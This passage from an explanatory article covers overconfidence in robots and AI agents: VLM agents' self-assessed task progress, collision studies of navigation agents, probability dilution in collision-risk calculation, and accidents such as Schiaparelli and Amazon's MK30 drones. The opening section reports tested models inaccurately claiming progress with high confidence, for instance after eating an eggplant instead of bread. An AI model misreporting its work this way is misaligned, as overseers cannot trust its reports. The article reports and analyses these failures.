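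Before each task, the model predicted which requirements it would meet. At every step, it reported which ones it had met, updated its prediction, and classified the effect of its last action as progress, no change or regression. After the task, it reviewed the result. It stated its confidence in every answer, which Yang and colleagues compared with the simulator's records.

In the last third of a run, all eight models overestimated how much of the task they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They recognized real progress fairly well, but often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed setbacks. In one run, an agent tasked with eating bread ate an eggplant instead and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another, the agent dropped its bread, took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating, and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread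 was visible on the floor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped a mop it needed and reported no change with 99% confidence.

Misreading the camera image alone cannot explain these errors, because each model also received a text record of its own position and of the locations and available states of visible objects. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, to sort the false reports of progress by cause. Of GPT-6 Luna's false reports, 71.3% involved the wrong object. For GPT-6.1 Terra, 53.6% involved the right object, but the action had not met a requirement.

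These errors also distorted the models' forecasts. When a model changed its forecast after falsely reporting progress, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 30.6 points on average, and the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27.3 points.

### Confidence that ranks errors but overstates accuracy

The models' confidence was generally too high, but it still helped somewhat to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For reports on current progress, the ROC-AUC ranged from 63% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 93% for GPT-6.1 Terra. For reports on the last action, it ranged from 53% to 83%, with the same two models at the extremes.

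Yang and colleagues measured calibration by grouping reports with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its reports that were correct. If a model's confidence in a group averages 90% and 70% of the reports are correct, the gap is 20 points. The average gap for reports on the last action ranged from 5.6 points for GPT-6.1 Terra to 30.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Rescaling the models' confidence with a simple curve fitted to other tasks reduced the gap for every model and every type of report.

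Rescaling a model's confidence scores cannot add information about which reports are wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports on its last action, rescaling reduced the gap between confidence and the share of correct reports from 20.4 points to 0.03, but only by giving all the reports nearly the same confidence. A robot could not use these nearly uniform scores to decide which actions to check again.

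### Collisions inside successful runs

In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied collisions by six agents on 1,839 simulated R2R-CE routes. Two, StreamVLN and OmniNav, are vision-language-action models, which output movements directly. ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan over a graph of places. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent networks from 2020.

R2R-CE counts a run as a success if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, even if it hits things on the way. The simulator also usually lets an agent slide along a wall after driving into it. With sliding enabled, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included at least one collision, depending on the agent. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with a collision.

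Pham and colleagues then ran the same routes with sliding disabled, so that a forward command into an obstacle left the agent at or near the same place. Success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Many agents repeated the blocked command. StreamVLN averaged about 200 collision steps per run and CMA about 300, out of a maximum of 500 steps.

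The number of collisions a test finds also depends on how it detects them. Some navigation software infers a collision when the agent fails to move, but a sliding agent keeps moving. With sliding on, this method missed the collisions in 77.7% to 87.6% of the runs that had any. Pham and colleagues counted a collision whenever the simulator shortened a forward movement at the edge of the walkable floor. This count does not measure the force of an impact or any damage.

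### Signals that predict a collision

Pham and colleagues tested whether an agent's scores for its possible actions could predict a collision within the next three movements, with sliding along obstacles turned off. They used each of three signals as a predictor: how evenly the scores were spread, the gap between the top two options, and the probability of stopping.

| Signal | ROC-AUC across the agents |
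|---|---|
| Agent's own scores | 30.1% to 67.3% |
| Clearance ahead, from depth images | 75.9% to 83.2% |
| Earlier blocked movement at the same pose | 86.2% to 98.1% |

A ROC-AUC well below 50% can still be useful, because the signal can be reversed. But evenly spread scores predicted danger for ETP-R1 (ROC-AUC 67.3%) and weakly predicted safety for Seq2Seq (41.2%), so a warning based on these scores would need separate tuning for each agent.

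The scores rank actions by how well they follow the instruction, so an agent can strongly prefer "forward" when a chair is in the way. The hidden activations may contain better evidence, as they do in VGGT, but Pham and colleagues did not test them. Choosing a different high-scoring action would rarely help, because only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions had a safe alternative with a score close to the chosen action's.

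Movement history scored highest because a blocked command almost always fails again from the same place, but movement history cannot predict the first collision there. At poses where no movement had been blocked before, depth still reached 71.4% to 85.1%, compared with 47.8% to 64.5% for the agents' own scores.

### A guard between the agent and the motors

Pham and colleagues built a collision guard that uses depth and movement history to check every forward command. The guard blocks the command if the same movement has already failed at that pose, or if the depth image shows that the step would leave less than 5 cm of clearance. It then looks for a clear heading within 90° on either side, turns there, takes one checked step forward and returns control to the agent. If no heading is clear, it turns towards the most open one without moving forward. To avoid trapping the agent, it stops enforcing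 the depth check after blocking several commands.

The table shows results without and with the guard on R2R-CE, with sliding off.

| Agent | Success rate | Success without any collision | Collision steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 |
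| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 |

Most of the gain in success came from freeing agents that would otherwise have stayed stuck. When sliding was on, the guard barely changed success rates but raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

For ETP-R1, history alone raised overall success to 57.6% but left collision-free success at 29.1%. Depth alone raised overall success only to 52.9%, but it raised collision-free success to 39.2%, as much as the full guard did.

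Even with the guard, 27% to 56% of successful runs in the table contained a collision. Perception is the main remaining limit. When Pham and colleagues gave the guard the simulator's true map of walkable floor and kept the escape movements the same, ETP-R1's collision-free success rose to 61.3%. The guard has not been tested on a physical robot, where drifting odometry would make it harder to recognize a pose where a movement had failed.

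### Failures in simulated warehouses

Pham and colleagues' agents were trained or designed for navigation. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead tested general-purpose models, eleven in the latest version, in 24 simulated warehouses with moving workers and forklifts. At each step, a model received a camera image, its exact position and heading, the goal's coordinates, and notes on the last five steps. Errors in estimating position or heading therefore cannot explain its failures.

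Success here means finishing within 2 m of the goal. The blocked share is the average share of forward steps that covered less than 95% of the commanded distance.

| Model | Success rate | Forward steps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.0% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 41.7% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 21.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 3.8% |
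| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.8% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.7% | 9.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 3.2% | 13.3% |

Success rate was a poor guide to safety. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest blocked steps but reached only a fifth of its goals. Moving obstacles hardly changed GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate but raised its share of blocked steps from 9.7% to 15.7%.

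Without notes to serve as memory, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 9.4% of runs, compared with 59.4% with notes on five steps and 46.9% with notes on ten. Li and colleagues suspect that ten steps of notes did worse than five because the older notes no longer matched the agent's immediate surroundings. Adding an overhead map to the camera image and five-step notes raised success to 81.3%. With the map alone, the model succeeded in 62.5% of runs, but 25.5% of its forward steps were blocked. The model could use the map to choose a route but needed the camera to avoid nearby obstacles.

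Other failures appear to come from the choice of action. Gemini 3.8 Flash had few collisions but drove into an aisle separated from the goal and finished 18.4 m from it. GPT-5 Mini reached a rack and spent 91% of its actions turning instead of leaving the blocked area. Claude Sonnet 5 kept pushing along a rack, with 95% of its forward steps blocked, although it had been instructed to turn if a forward command had not changed its position. In another run, Qwen3.8 Flash described the loop it was stuck in but did not leave it.

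Older models showed a similar gap between seeing and acting. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier in a simulated home. The models were fairly good at describing visible objects and planning tasks. But when they had to use basic movements to find an object, approach it and centre it in view, the best model, OpenAI's o3, succeeded only about 35% of the time.

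### Language-guided navigation on a real robot

In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, a café and a garden. Each system made 100 runs, and any collision ended the run. JanusVLN, which builds on the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VGGT, turned images from one forward-facing camera directly into movements. CLASH used a panoramic camera and a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to choose intermediate destinations, and a lidar-based SLAM system drove the robot to them.

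| System | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Runs with a collision on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JanusVLN | 61% | 22% | 51% |
| CLASH | 66% | 51% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute JanusVLN's collisions partly to perception and partly to memory. The camera had a narrow view, and the system did not measure distance directly. An obstacle seen from afar could also leave the view as the robot approached. Without a lasting record of it, the model could treat the space ahead as free and drive the robot into the obstacle.

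CLASH's lidar map prevented most of the collisions seen with JanusVLN, but CLASH still collided in two of the ten places, both times because of steps lower than the lidar's scanning plane. The mapping software marked the steps as passable floor, and the part of the system that chose destinations did not check whether they were safe.

The comparison does not show how much each component contributed, because the two systems differed in their cameras, distance sensors, memory and control software. CLASH completed none of the ten tasks that required the robot to retrace its steps, while JanusVLN completed two.

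## How does a wrong belief lead to a collision?

CLASH hit the steps because its map did not mark them as obstacles. A robot can also hit an obstacle that is on its map if a wrong pose estimate makes the software miscalculate the distance to it. The effect of a pose error depends on whether the robot's sensors can detect the obstacle at that moment, how much clearance the planner leaves, and how the controller responds when the estimate changes.

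### Obstacles in view and obstacles from the map

Suppose the hospital robot's position estimate is right but its heading estimate is off by 2°. Its map contains a glass door 20 m ahead, which the lidar cannot detect. The software calculates the door's direction from the map and the heading, so it places the door 20 × sin 2°, or 0.70 m, to one side of where it is.

The same heading error hardly affects a trolley that the lidar can see, because the lidar measures the trolley's position relative to the robot. Call that measurement r, the estimated position p and the rotation matrix for the estimated heading R. The software enters the trolley in the map at

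m = p + Rr.

To plan a path, the robot converts an obstacle's map position m back to a position relative to itself, r = Rᵀ(m − p), where p and R are its estimated position and orientation. The errors in p and R cancel if the robot used the same estimates to compute m. For the glass door, m comes from an older map, so these errors do not cancel.

The cancellation holds only while the pose error stays the same. If the trolley leaves the robot's view and the position error then grows by 10 cm, the remembered trolley is 10 cm out of place. Pose errors are most dangerous when the robot has to avoid something it cannot currently see, such as a downward staircase or a no-entry zone that an operator has drawn on the map.

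Mixing old and live data can also stop a robot that has room to pass. If the map places a 1 m doorway 40 cm to the left of where the lidar detects it, the two sets of door frames leave a gap of only 60 cm, so a robot 60 cm wide has no clearance. A wrong pose can also cause laser beams travelling down an open corridor to erase a real wall from the occupancy map.

### Margins, paths and steering

Planners usually keep the robot a safety margin away from each obstacle. A 20 cm margin is enough for a 2° heading error when stored obstacles are up to 5.7 m away. The glass door at 20 m is beyond that range, but if other measurements keep the position estimate correct, its displacement shrinks as the robot approaches, to 17 cm at 5 m and 7 cm at 2 m. If the robot travels the 20 m by odometry alone, the heading error produces a position error of 0.70 m by the time it arrives.

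Some planners calculate the margin from the reported covariance. For Fast-LIO2 on the Oxford track described earlier, a margin of three standard deviations would be 2 mm, although the track was accurate to only about 6 cm.

The controller then steers to remove any difference between the path and the estimated pose. If the estimate is 40 cm too far to the left, the controller moves the robot until the estimate lies on the path, which puts the robot 40 cm to the right of the path. The recorded tracking error is still close to zero, so a low error in the log is no evidence that the robot was on its path.

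A sudden change in the estimate causes a sharper reaction. Suppose a loop closure shifts the estimated pose 40 cm sideways between two control cycles. Pure pursuit, a common steering rule, aims for a point on the path a set distance ahead and drives an arc with a curvature of 2y/L², where y is the sideways offset of that point and L is the distance to it. With y = 0.4 m and L = 1 m, the curvature is 0.8 per metre. At 1 metre per second, the robot starts turning at 46° per second towards whatever is beside it.

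A jump in the robot's pose estimate can cause a collision even when it makes the estimate more accurate. If the estimate jumps by 40 cm, a trolley recorded before the jump keeps its old map coordinates, so its position relative to the robot is now wrong by 40 cm. One way to guard against this is to use the odometry pose, which drifts but does not jump, for avoiding nearby obstacles, and the corrected map pose only for the overall route.

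### Do the poses fit the map?

Mostegel, Ye and colleagues argue in *Overlap Displacement Error* that a path planner needs poses that agree with its map, and that standard accuracy scores do not measure this agreement. A robot that drives 1 km in one direction and accumulates a 10 m error may have no trouble, because everything nearby in its map has almost the same error. If the robot drives a loop and returns with that error, it records the starting area a second time, 10 m from the first copy.

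Their measure, the overlap displacement error, compares moments when the sensor covers the same patch of floor according to the estimated poses. If the estimate is 50 cm too far to the left on both occasions, both scans put a wall in the same place, and the displacement is zero. If it is 10 cm off the first time and 50 cm off the second, the wall appears twice, 40 cm apart. To include rotation, the measure uses the transformation

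D = qᵢ gᵢ⁻¹ gⱼ qⱼ⁻¹,

where q is an estimated pose, g is the true pose, and i and j are the two moments. The displacement of a point x is the distance between Dx and x. The overlap displacement error at moment i is the average of this distance over all the other moments when the sensor covered the same point.

Mostegel and colleagues tested the overlap displacement error on an artificial route with a jump of 40 cm and 3°. It peaked exactly where the jump occurred. Absolute trajectory error, a standard accuracy score, did not show the jump at all, because it first shifts and rotates the whole estimated route to fit the true one, which spread the error along the route. On a version with slow drift, the overlap displacement error also peaked where the route crossed itself, and nearly 50 cm of displacement built up in the map there.

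How accurate a robot's pose estimate must be also depends on the range of its sensor. If the heading error changes by 2° between two scans, a wall 15 m away moves by 52 cm in the map, but a wall 2.5 m away moves by only 9 cm. On recordings from an indoor robot, a lidar with a 15 m range required much more consistent poses than a depth camera with a 2.5 m range. Mostegel and colleagues suggest that with only the camera, even wheel odometry could be enough in simple settings.

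The measure requires the true poses, so it can be used in testing but not to warn a robot during operation. It also treats obstacles and empty floor alike, so its value can be high where there is nothing to hit.

### A limit on the probability of collision

Instead of relying on a fixed margin, a planner can limit the computed probability of a collision. Such a rule is a chance constraint. In one common form, it requires

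P(collision at step t) ≤ δ for every step t of the plan,

where δ is the limit, for example 5%. The risk of a whole trip can be higher than δ, because the trip has many steps.

Suppose the robot is about to pass a person, and the two touch if their centres come within 0.5 m of each other. The estimated distance between the centres is 1 m, measured sideways. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of s metres, the computed collision probability is

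F((0.5 − 1)/s) − F((−0.5 − 1)/s),

where F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Reported standard deviation | Computed collision probability | Does a 5% limit allow the path? | Share of head-on collisions the limit would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.00003% | Yes | 100% |
| 1 m | 24% | No | 96% |
| 5 m | 8% | No | 67% |
| 10 m | 4% | Yes | 0% |

The last column gives the share of noisy estimates that would break the 5% limit and stop the robot, if the two centres are really on course to meet and the reported standard deviation is correct.

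The limit rejects the path only if the robot's reported standard deviation is between about 0.3 m and 7.9 m, so it allows the path both when the robot reports near certainty and when it is lost. If the robot reports 0.1 m but its errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, it accepts a path with a 24% chance of contact. On a head-on course, the robot would stop in only 49% of cases, compared with 96% if it reported its errors correctly.

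The lost robot's estimate of its uncertainty is accurate, but the rule no longer works. With a standard deviation of 10 m, the distribution is so flat that no 1 m stretch contains more than 4% of the probability. Even an estimate that puts the person directly in front of the robot would satisfy the 5% limit.

### Probability dilution

When uncertainty grows very large, the computed collision probability falls, an effect called probability dilution. In the example, the probability peaks at 24% when the standard deviation is about 0.95 m, then declines as the estimate gets worse.

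Much of the research on dilution concerns satellites. Operators predict close approaches days ahead and typically move a satellite if the computed collision probability is at least 1 in 10,000. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the problem to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably not side by side, but only because there are so many spaces. The same low probability is based on evidence of where the cars are if we know that they are at opposite ends. For NASA's collision-avoidance programme, they classify a low probability based on precise data as "safe" and one based on poor data as "no conclusion".

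Noise also makes objects appear further apart than they are. In two dimensions, the average squared estimated distance equals the true squared distance plus the error variances along both axes. If a robot and a person will pass 0.5 m apart and each axis has an error of 1 m, the typical estimated distance is √(0.25 + 1 + 1), or 1.5 m. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, use this to explain why computed collision probabilities tend to be too low. They see no paradox in dilution, because the two objects will either collide or not, and the computed probability is only an estimate, which poor data make unreliable. They recommend estimating the miss distance instead, with a confidence interval.

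### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, trace dilution to a general property of probabilities that express belief. Their theorem states that there are always false statements that have a high chance of receiving a high probability. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, gives a version of it in symbols. Let Π be the probability that a method assigns after seeing the data, and let θ be the true value. Then there is a statement H and a level α such that H is false for θ, and yet

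P(Π(H) ≥ 1 − α) > α.

So the method gives the false statement a probability of at least 1 − α more often than a fraction α of the time.

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a robot's belief about its position along a corridor has a standard deviation of 1 m. No 2 cm stretch of the corridor can then hold more than 0.8% of the probability, including the stretch around the robot's true position. The robot will therefore always give a probability of at least 99.2% to the false statement that it is not in that stretch.

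Nobody would act on that statement, and the theorem does not identify which statements cause trouble in practice. "The robot will not touch the person" can be a troublesome one, because it also excludes only a small region. When the belief is spread over an area much larger than that region, the statement gets a high probability whether or not it is true.

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) gives an example of two satellites that will collide if they come within 2.00 units of each other, and whose true closest distance will be 1.99. In one simulated case, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5.00. The usual calculation gives a collision probability of just under 5%, while the paper's alternative, a confidence distribution, gives 22%. The confidence distribution is built directly for the distance, so that if a collision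 is coming, it gives more than 95% confidence in a miss at most 5% of the time.

In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021), Martin, Balch and Ferson point out that this guarantee covers only one-sided questions, such as whether the distance is below a limit. If the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution can still give high confidence to the false statement that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They accept that satellite operators need to answer only the one-sided question. The same is true of a robot checking its clearance from one obstacle.

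### Checking whether uncertainty regions overlap

Balch and colleagues propose replacing the collision probability with an uncertainty ellipsoid drawn around each object's estimated position. If the ellipsoids overlap at the closest approach, the operator treats the encounter as dangerous.

Suppose each ellipsoid has a 97.5% chance of containing its object's true position, and the test allows for the objects' sizes. If the objects are going to collide, the ellipsoids can be separate only if at least one doesn't contain its object's true position. That happens at most 5% of the time (2.5% + 2.5%), however imprecise the data are.

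In the corridor example, the equivalent is a 95% interval for the distance between the robot and the person. With a standard deviation of 10 m, the interval runs from −18.6 m to 20.6 m, which includes the contact zone, so the lost robot stops. With a reported standard deviation of 0.1 m, it runs from 0.80 m to 1.20 m, and the robot drives on. If the reported standard deviation is too small, the test fails in the same way as the chance constraint. The test's guarantee requires unbiased errors and a correct covariance, whereas conformal margins are based on past measured errors.

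The test can also make a robot useless. With a standard deviation of 10 m, the robot could move only if its estimated distance from every obstacle were more than 20 m.

### Is the low probability a mistake?

Many Bayesians reply that a low collision probability is correct when little is known. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* argues that accidental collisions are rare for any given pair of satellites, so someone who knows nothing about a pair should consider a collision unlikely. The commenter recommends better tracking. If tracking cannot be made more accurate than 100 m, the commenter says operators should avoid approaches closer than about 100 m and accept that most of their manoeuvres will be unnecessary. In practice, this rule is close to the ellipsoid test.

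The limit can also reflect how bad a collision is compared with a stop. If a collision is 100 times as bad, the robot should stop whenever the probability of collision exceeds 1%, so the lost robot should stop at 4%. A fixed 5% limit also leaves out the option of taking another scan, which is much more useful to a lost robot than to one that knows its position.

This reply works only if the starting assumptions suit the setting. Morris, Hejduk and Newman explain in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the standard satellite calculation treats every possible miss, near or far, as equally likely beforehand. They argue that this can be a fair description of ignorance but may not match how often misses of each size occur. The assumption would be a poor one in a hospital corridor. If a robot could be anywhere along a 20 m corridor in which five trolleys each block 1 m of its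 lane, the chance that its position overlaps a trolley is 25%. A planner that checks one trolley at a time would calculate only a 5% chance for each.

Martin also answers Bayesians in their own terms, arguing that because of false confidence, people who act on such probabilities risk losing money, much as they would by betting on inconsistent odds.

Morris and colleagues calculated that, given the tracking errors three NASA missions recorded from 2021 to 2024, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would catch 71% of real collisions for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for FGRST, a space telescope. A test whose starting assumption is a collision, rejected only if the data contradict it, could catch 99.99%, but they report that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

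Hejduk and colleagues found a similar drawback in a simplified ellipsoid test, which they applied to about 11,000 close approaches involving 12 spacecraft. One day before the closest approach, the usual limit would have required 33 manoeuvres and the ellipsoid test 335. They advise operators to keep the usual limit and not to move a satellite when the data are inconclusive. Manoeuvres carry their own risks, and about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track anyway.

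These reasons matter less for a slow ground robot, which can usually stop and scan again with little downside. A drone in strong wind or a car on a motorway may not be able to wait safely.

### Four combinations in a crowded corridor

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tested how wrong uncertainty estimates affect a robot that plans with a chance constraint. The simulated robot drove 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide, among people walking along or across it. The corridor had no landmarks, so the robot's position estimate depended mainly on odometry.

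Every 50 milliseconds, the planner simulates 400 possible sequences of commands, each covering the next two seconds. It gives each sequence a penalty that includes its collision risk, averages the sequences with more weight on those with low penalties, and carries out only the first command of the averaged sequence. The risk calculation combines uncertainty about the robot's position with uncertainty about where each person will walk.

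Serfling and colleagues made each of these two uncertainties either too small or too large. For the robot's position, they changed the motion noise settings of its particle filter from the default of 0.2 to 0.001 or 0.4. For the people, they changed the initial covariance of the predictions and, in the underconfident version, also enlarged it at every step. They ran each combination at least 100 times. The table shows the results in the most crowded of three scenes.

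| Prediction of people | Localization | Success rate | Average speed | Predicted risk | Share of time in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

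A run succeeds if the robot gets within 2 m of the goal, even if it touches someone on the way. Contact means the centres of the robot and a person are less than 0.8 m apart. The simulation gives each person a generous radius of 0.5 m, so some of these contacts would be near misses in reality. The speed, risk and contact figures cover only successful runs, so they exclude more than half of the runs in the second row.

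When predictions were underconfident, also enlarging the localization uncertainty lowered the success rate from 95.4% to 67.3%. The robot drove faster, and its contact rate rose while its predicted risk fell by half. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which the two enlarged uncertainties spread the probability so thinly that the planner computed a low risk at each point and the robot drove more aggressively. They conclude that engineers cannot make a robot safe simply by enlarging its covariances.

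Overconfident predictions made the risk estimates too low. When both uncertainties were too small, the predicted risk was about one-fiftieth of the measured contact rate. Its log loss, which heavily penalizes a low stated risk when contact occurs, was 1.04, compared with about 0.19 for always predicting the average contact rate of 4.8%. Even the most cautious combination of the two uncertainties predicted a risk of 1.59%, while contact occurred 4.1% of the time.

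However, overconfident localization gave the higher success rate with both kinds of prediction. When the predictions were overconfident, enlarging the localization uncertainty cut the success rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 28 points in the case that Serfling and colleagues highlight. Both combinations with overconfident localization also did better than the default settings, which succeeded in 78.0% of runs. The pattern was similar in the medium scene, but in the least crowded scene all four combinations succeeded in at least 98% of runs.

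Part of this result may occur because pose errors cancel. If a robot measures people's positions relative to itself, an error in its own pose hardly changes its estimated distance from them, so adding the pose uncertainty to the collision calculation makes that distance look less certain than it is. The noise settings may also have changed the position estimate itself, not just its reported uncertainty. The experiment did not separate these explanations from dilution.

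It is also unclear how strict the planner's limit was. The paper's definition of the chance constraint implies a limit of 5% per step, but its formula for rejecting a sequence uses a threshold of 95%. With the higher threshold, the constraint would almost never rule out a sequence, and the risk would affect the robot's choices mainly through the cost of each sequence.

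## What happened in real accidents caused by a false belief?

Serfling and colleagues could compare predicted risk with actual contacts because they ran a simulation. After a real crash, investigators have to reconstruct the machine's belief from its logs. They usually report the values the software computed but not their covariance, so readers cannot calculate a NEES. The machine's actions still show how much it relied on a value. For example, a lander that switches off its engines kilometres above the ground had no working safeguard against a wrong altitude.

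### A Mars lander with a negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its test lander Schiaparelli on 19 October 2016, about two minutes after its parachute opened above Mars. An inquiry board set out the causes in ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), and the website West East Space gives the board's timeline.

When the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that its rotation exceeded the range of its IMU, which raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the navigation software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were rotating steadily at the limit of that range, although it was really swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165°, nearly upside down. The project had expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds, in which even a rotation of 1,000° per second would add only 15°.

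About a minute after the parachute opened, the radar switched on and began measuring the distance to the ground. The software converted each distance r into an altitude using the estimated tilt θ:

altitude = r cos θ.

Suppose the lander is hanging upright at 3.7 km with a radar beam pointing straight down. The correct tilt of 0° gives an altitude of 3.7 km. An erroneous tilt estimate of 165° has a cosine of −0.97, which gives an altitude of −3.6 km. The software had no rule for rejecting an altitude below the ground.

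One check did detect the conflict, when the changes in speed and altitude measured by the radar disagreed with those from the IMU for more than five seconds. The software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the limited radar data showed no fault. The error was in the orientation estimate, which the software continued to treat as correct.

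Because the computed altitude was below the release height, the lander dropped its parachute and started its thrusters. A second rule shut the thrusters down once the lander's energy was low enough. Per kilogram, this energy is

v²/2 + gh,

where v is the falling speed, g is Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²) and h is the altitude. At −3.6 km, the second term is about −13,300 joules, so the total is negative at any speed below about 160 m/s. The thrusters stopped after 3 seconds instead of 30. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

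According to BBC's *Schiaparelli*, the inquiry board believed the spacecraft could still have landed safely after the IMU error if it had had other checks. ESA said the flight had shown that software upgrades were needed and would improve its models of parachute behaviour.

### A lunar lander that rejected a correct altimeter

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. Because the reading differed from the software's own estimate, the software classified the sensor as faulty and rejected its altitude data from then on. SpaceNews identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder.

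The lander completed its braking as planned and slowed to less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. Descending that far at 1 m/s would have taken 83 minutes. The lander ran out of fuel on the way down, then apparently fell to the surface. The company's account does not explain why the error reached 5 km when the cliff was only 3 km high.

The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke, and it worked like the chi-squared gate in the corridor example. Simulations could have revealed the problem, but ispace changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new approach. The company said it would change the software and simulate a wider range of conditions for its next missions.

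In both accidents, a sensor's readings were correct but disagreed with the software's estimate. Schiaparelli's software forced the readings into its estimate, while ispace's software excluded them. Both programs treated the disagreement as a possible sensor fault and did not allow for an error in the estimate itself.

### Delivery drones that cut their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed while returning to a landing pad at a test range in Oregon. One cut power to its propellers at a height of 66 m, and the other did the same at 56 m four minutes later. Bloomberg's investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), found that faulty lidar readings had led the software to register that the drones had landed. Nobody was hurt.

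RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record of one of the crashes. The NTSB gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power.

Accounts differ on what disturbed the lidar. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain and that the drones were flying through light rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both accounts say that the altitude was wrong and that Amazon was testing new software.

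The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches on its underside that closed when it touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, its software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors (the two switches and the lidar) agreed. A faulty lidar reading would therefore not have registered as a landing while both switches were open. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

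Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the switches' function. It changed the system to combine several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes in March 2025. Amazon did not describe how the new system works, so outsiders cannot judge whether those inputs can fail together.

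### A helicopter over featureless sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made its 72nd and last flight on Mars on 18 January 2024. It estimated its velocity by tracking pebbles and other surface features with a downward-facing camera. Engineers had designed the system for flat, pebbly ground and up to five flights. By its last flight, the helicopter had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

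The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

Without visual features, a drone has to estimate its velocity by adding up accelerations. On Mars, a 1° error in the estimated tilt would produce a false sideways acceleration of 0.065 m/s², which adds up to a velocity error of about 0.8 m/s over 12 seconds. NASA JPL does not give the actual error, but photographs indicate that the Ingenuity helicopter touched down with a high sideways speed. It most likely hit a slope and tilted so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

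The investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses, and they describe several scenarios as possible. Ingenuity's first pilot, Håvard Grip, told SpaceNews that steep slopes may have contributed to the navigation error.

Of these accidents, this is the weakest example of confident misperception, because the helicopter's software could have detected the lack of features, and NASA JPL does not say how much uncertainty it reported. The helicopter, which never flew again, may have had a warning but no safe response, because it was already descending and had to land somewhere.

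### A pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying

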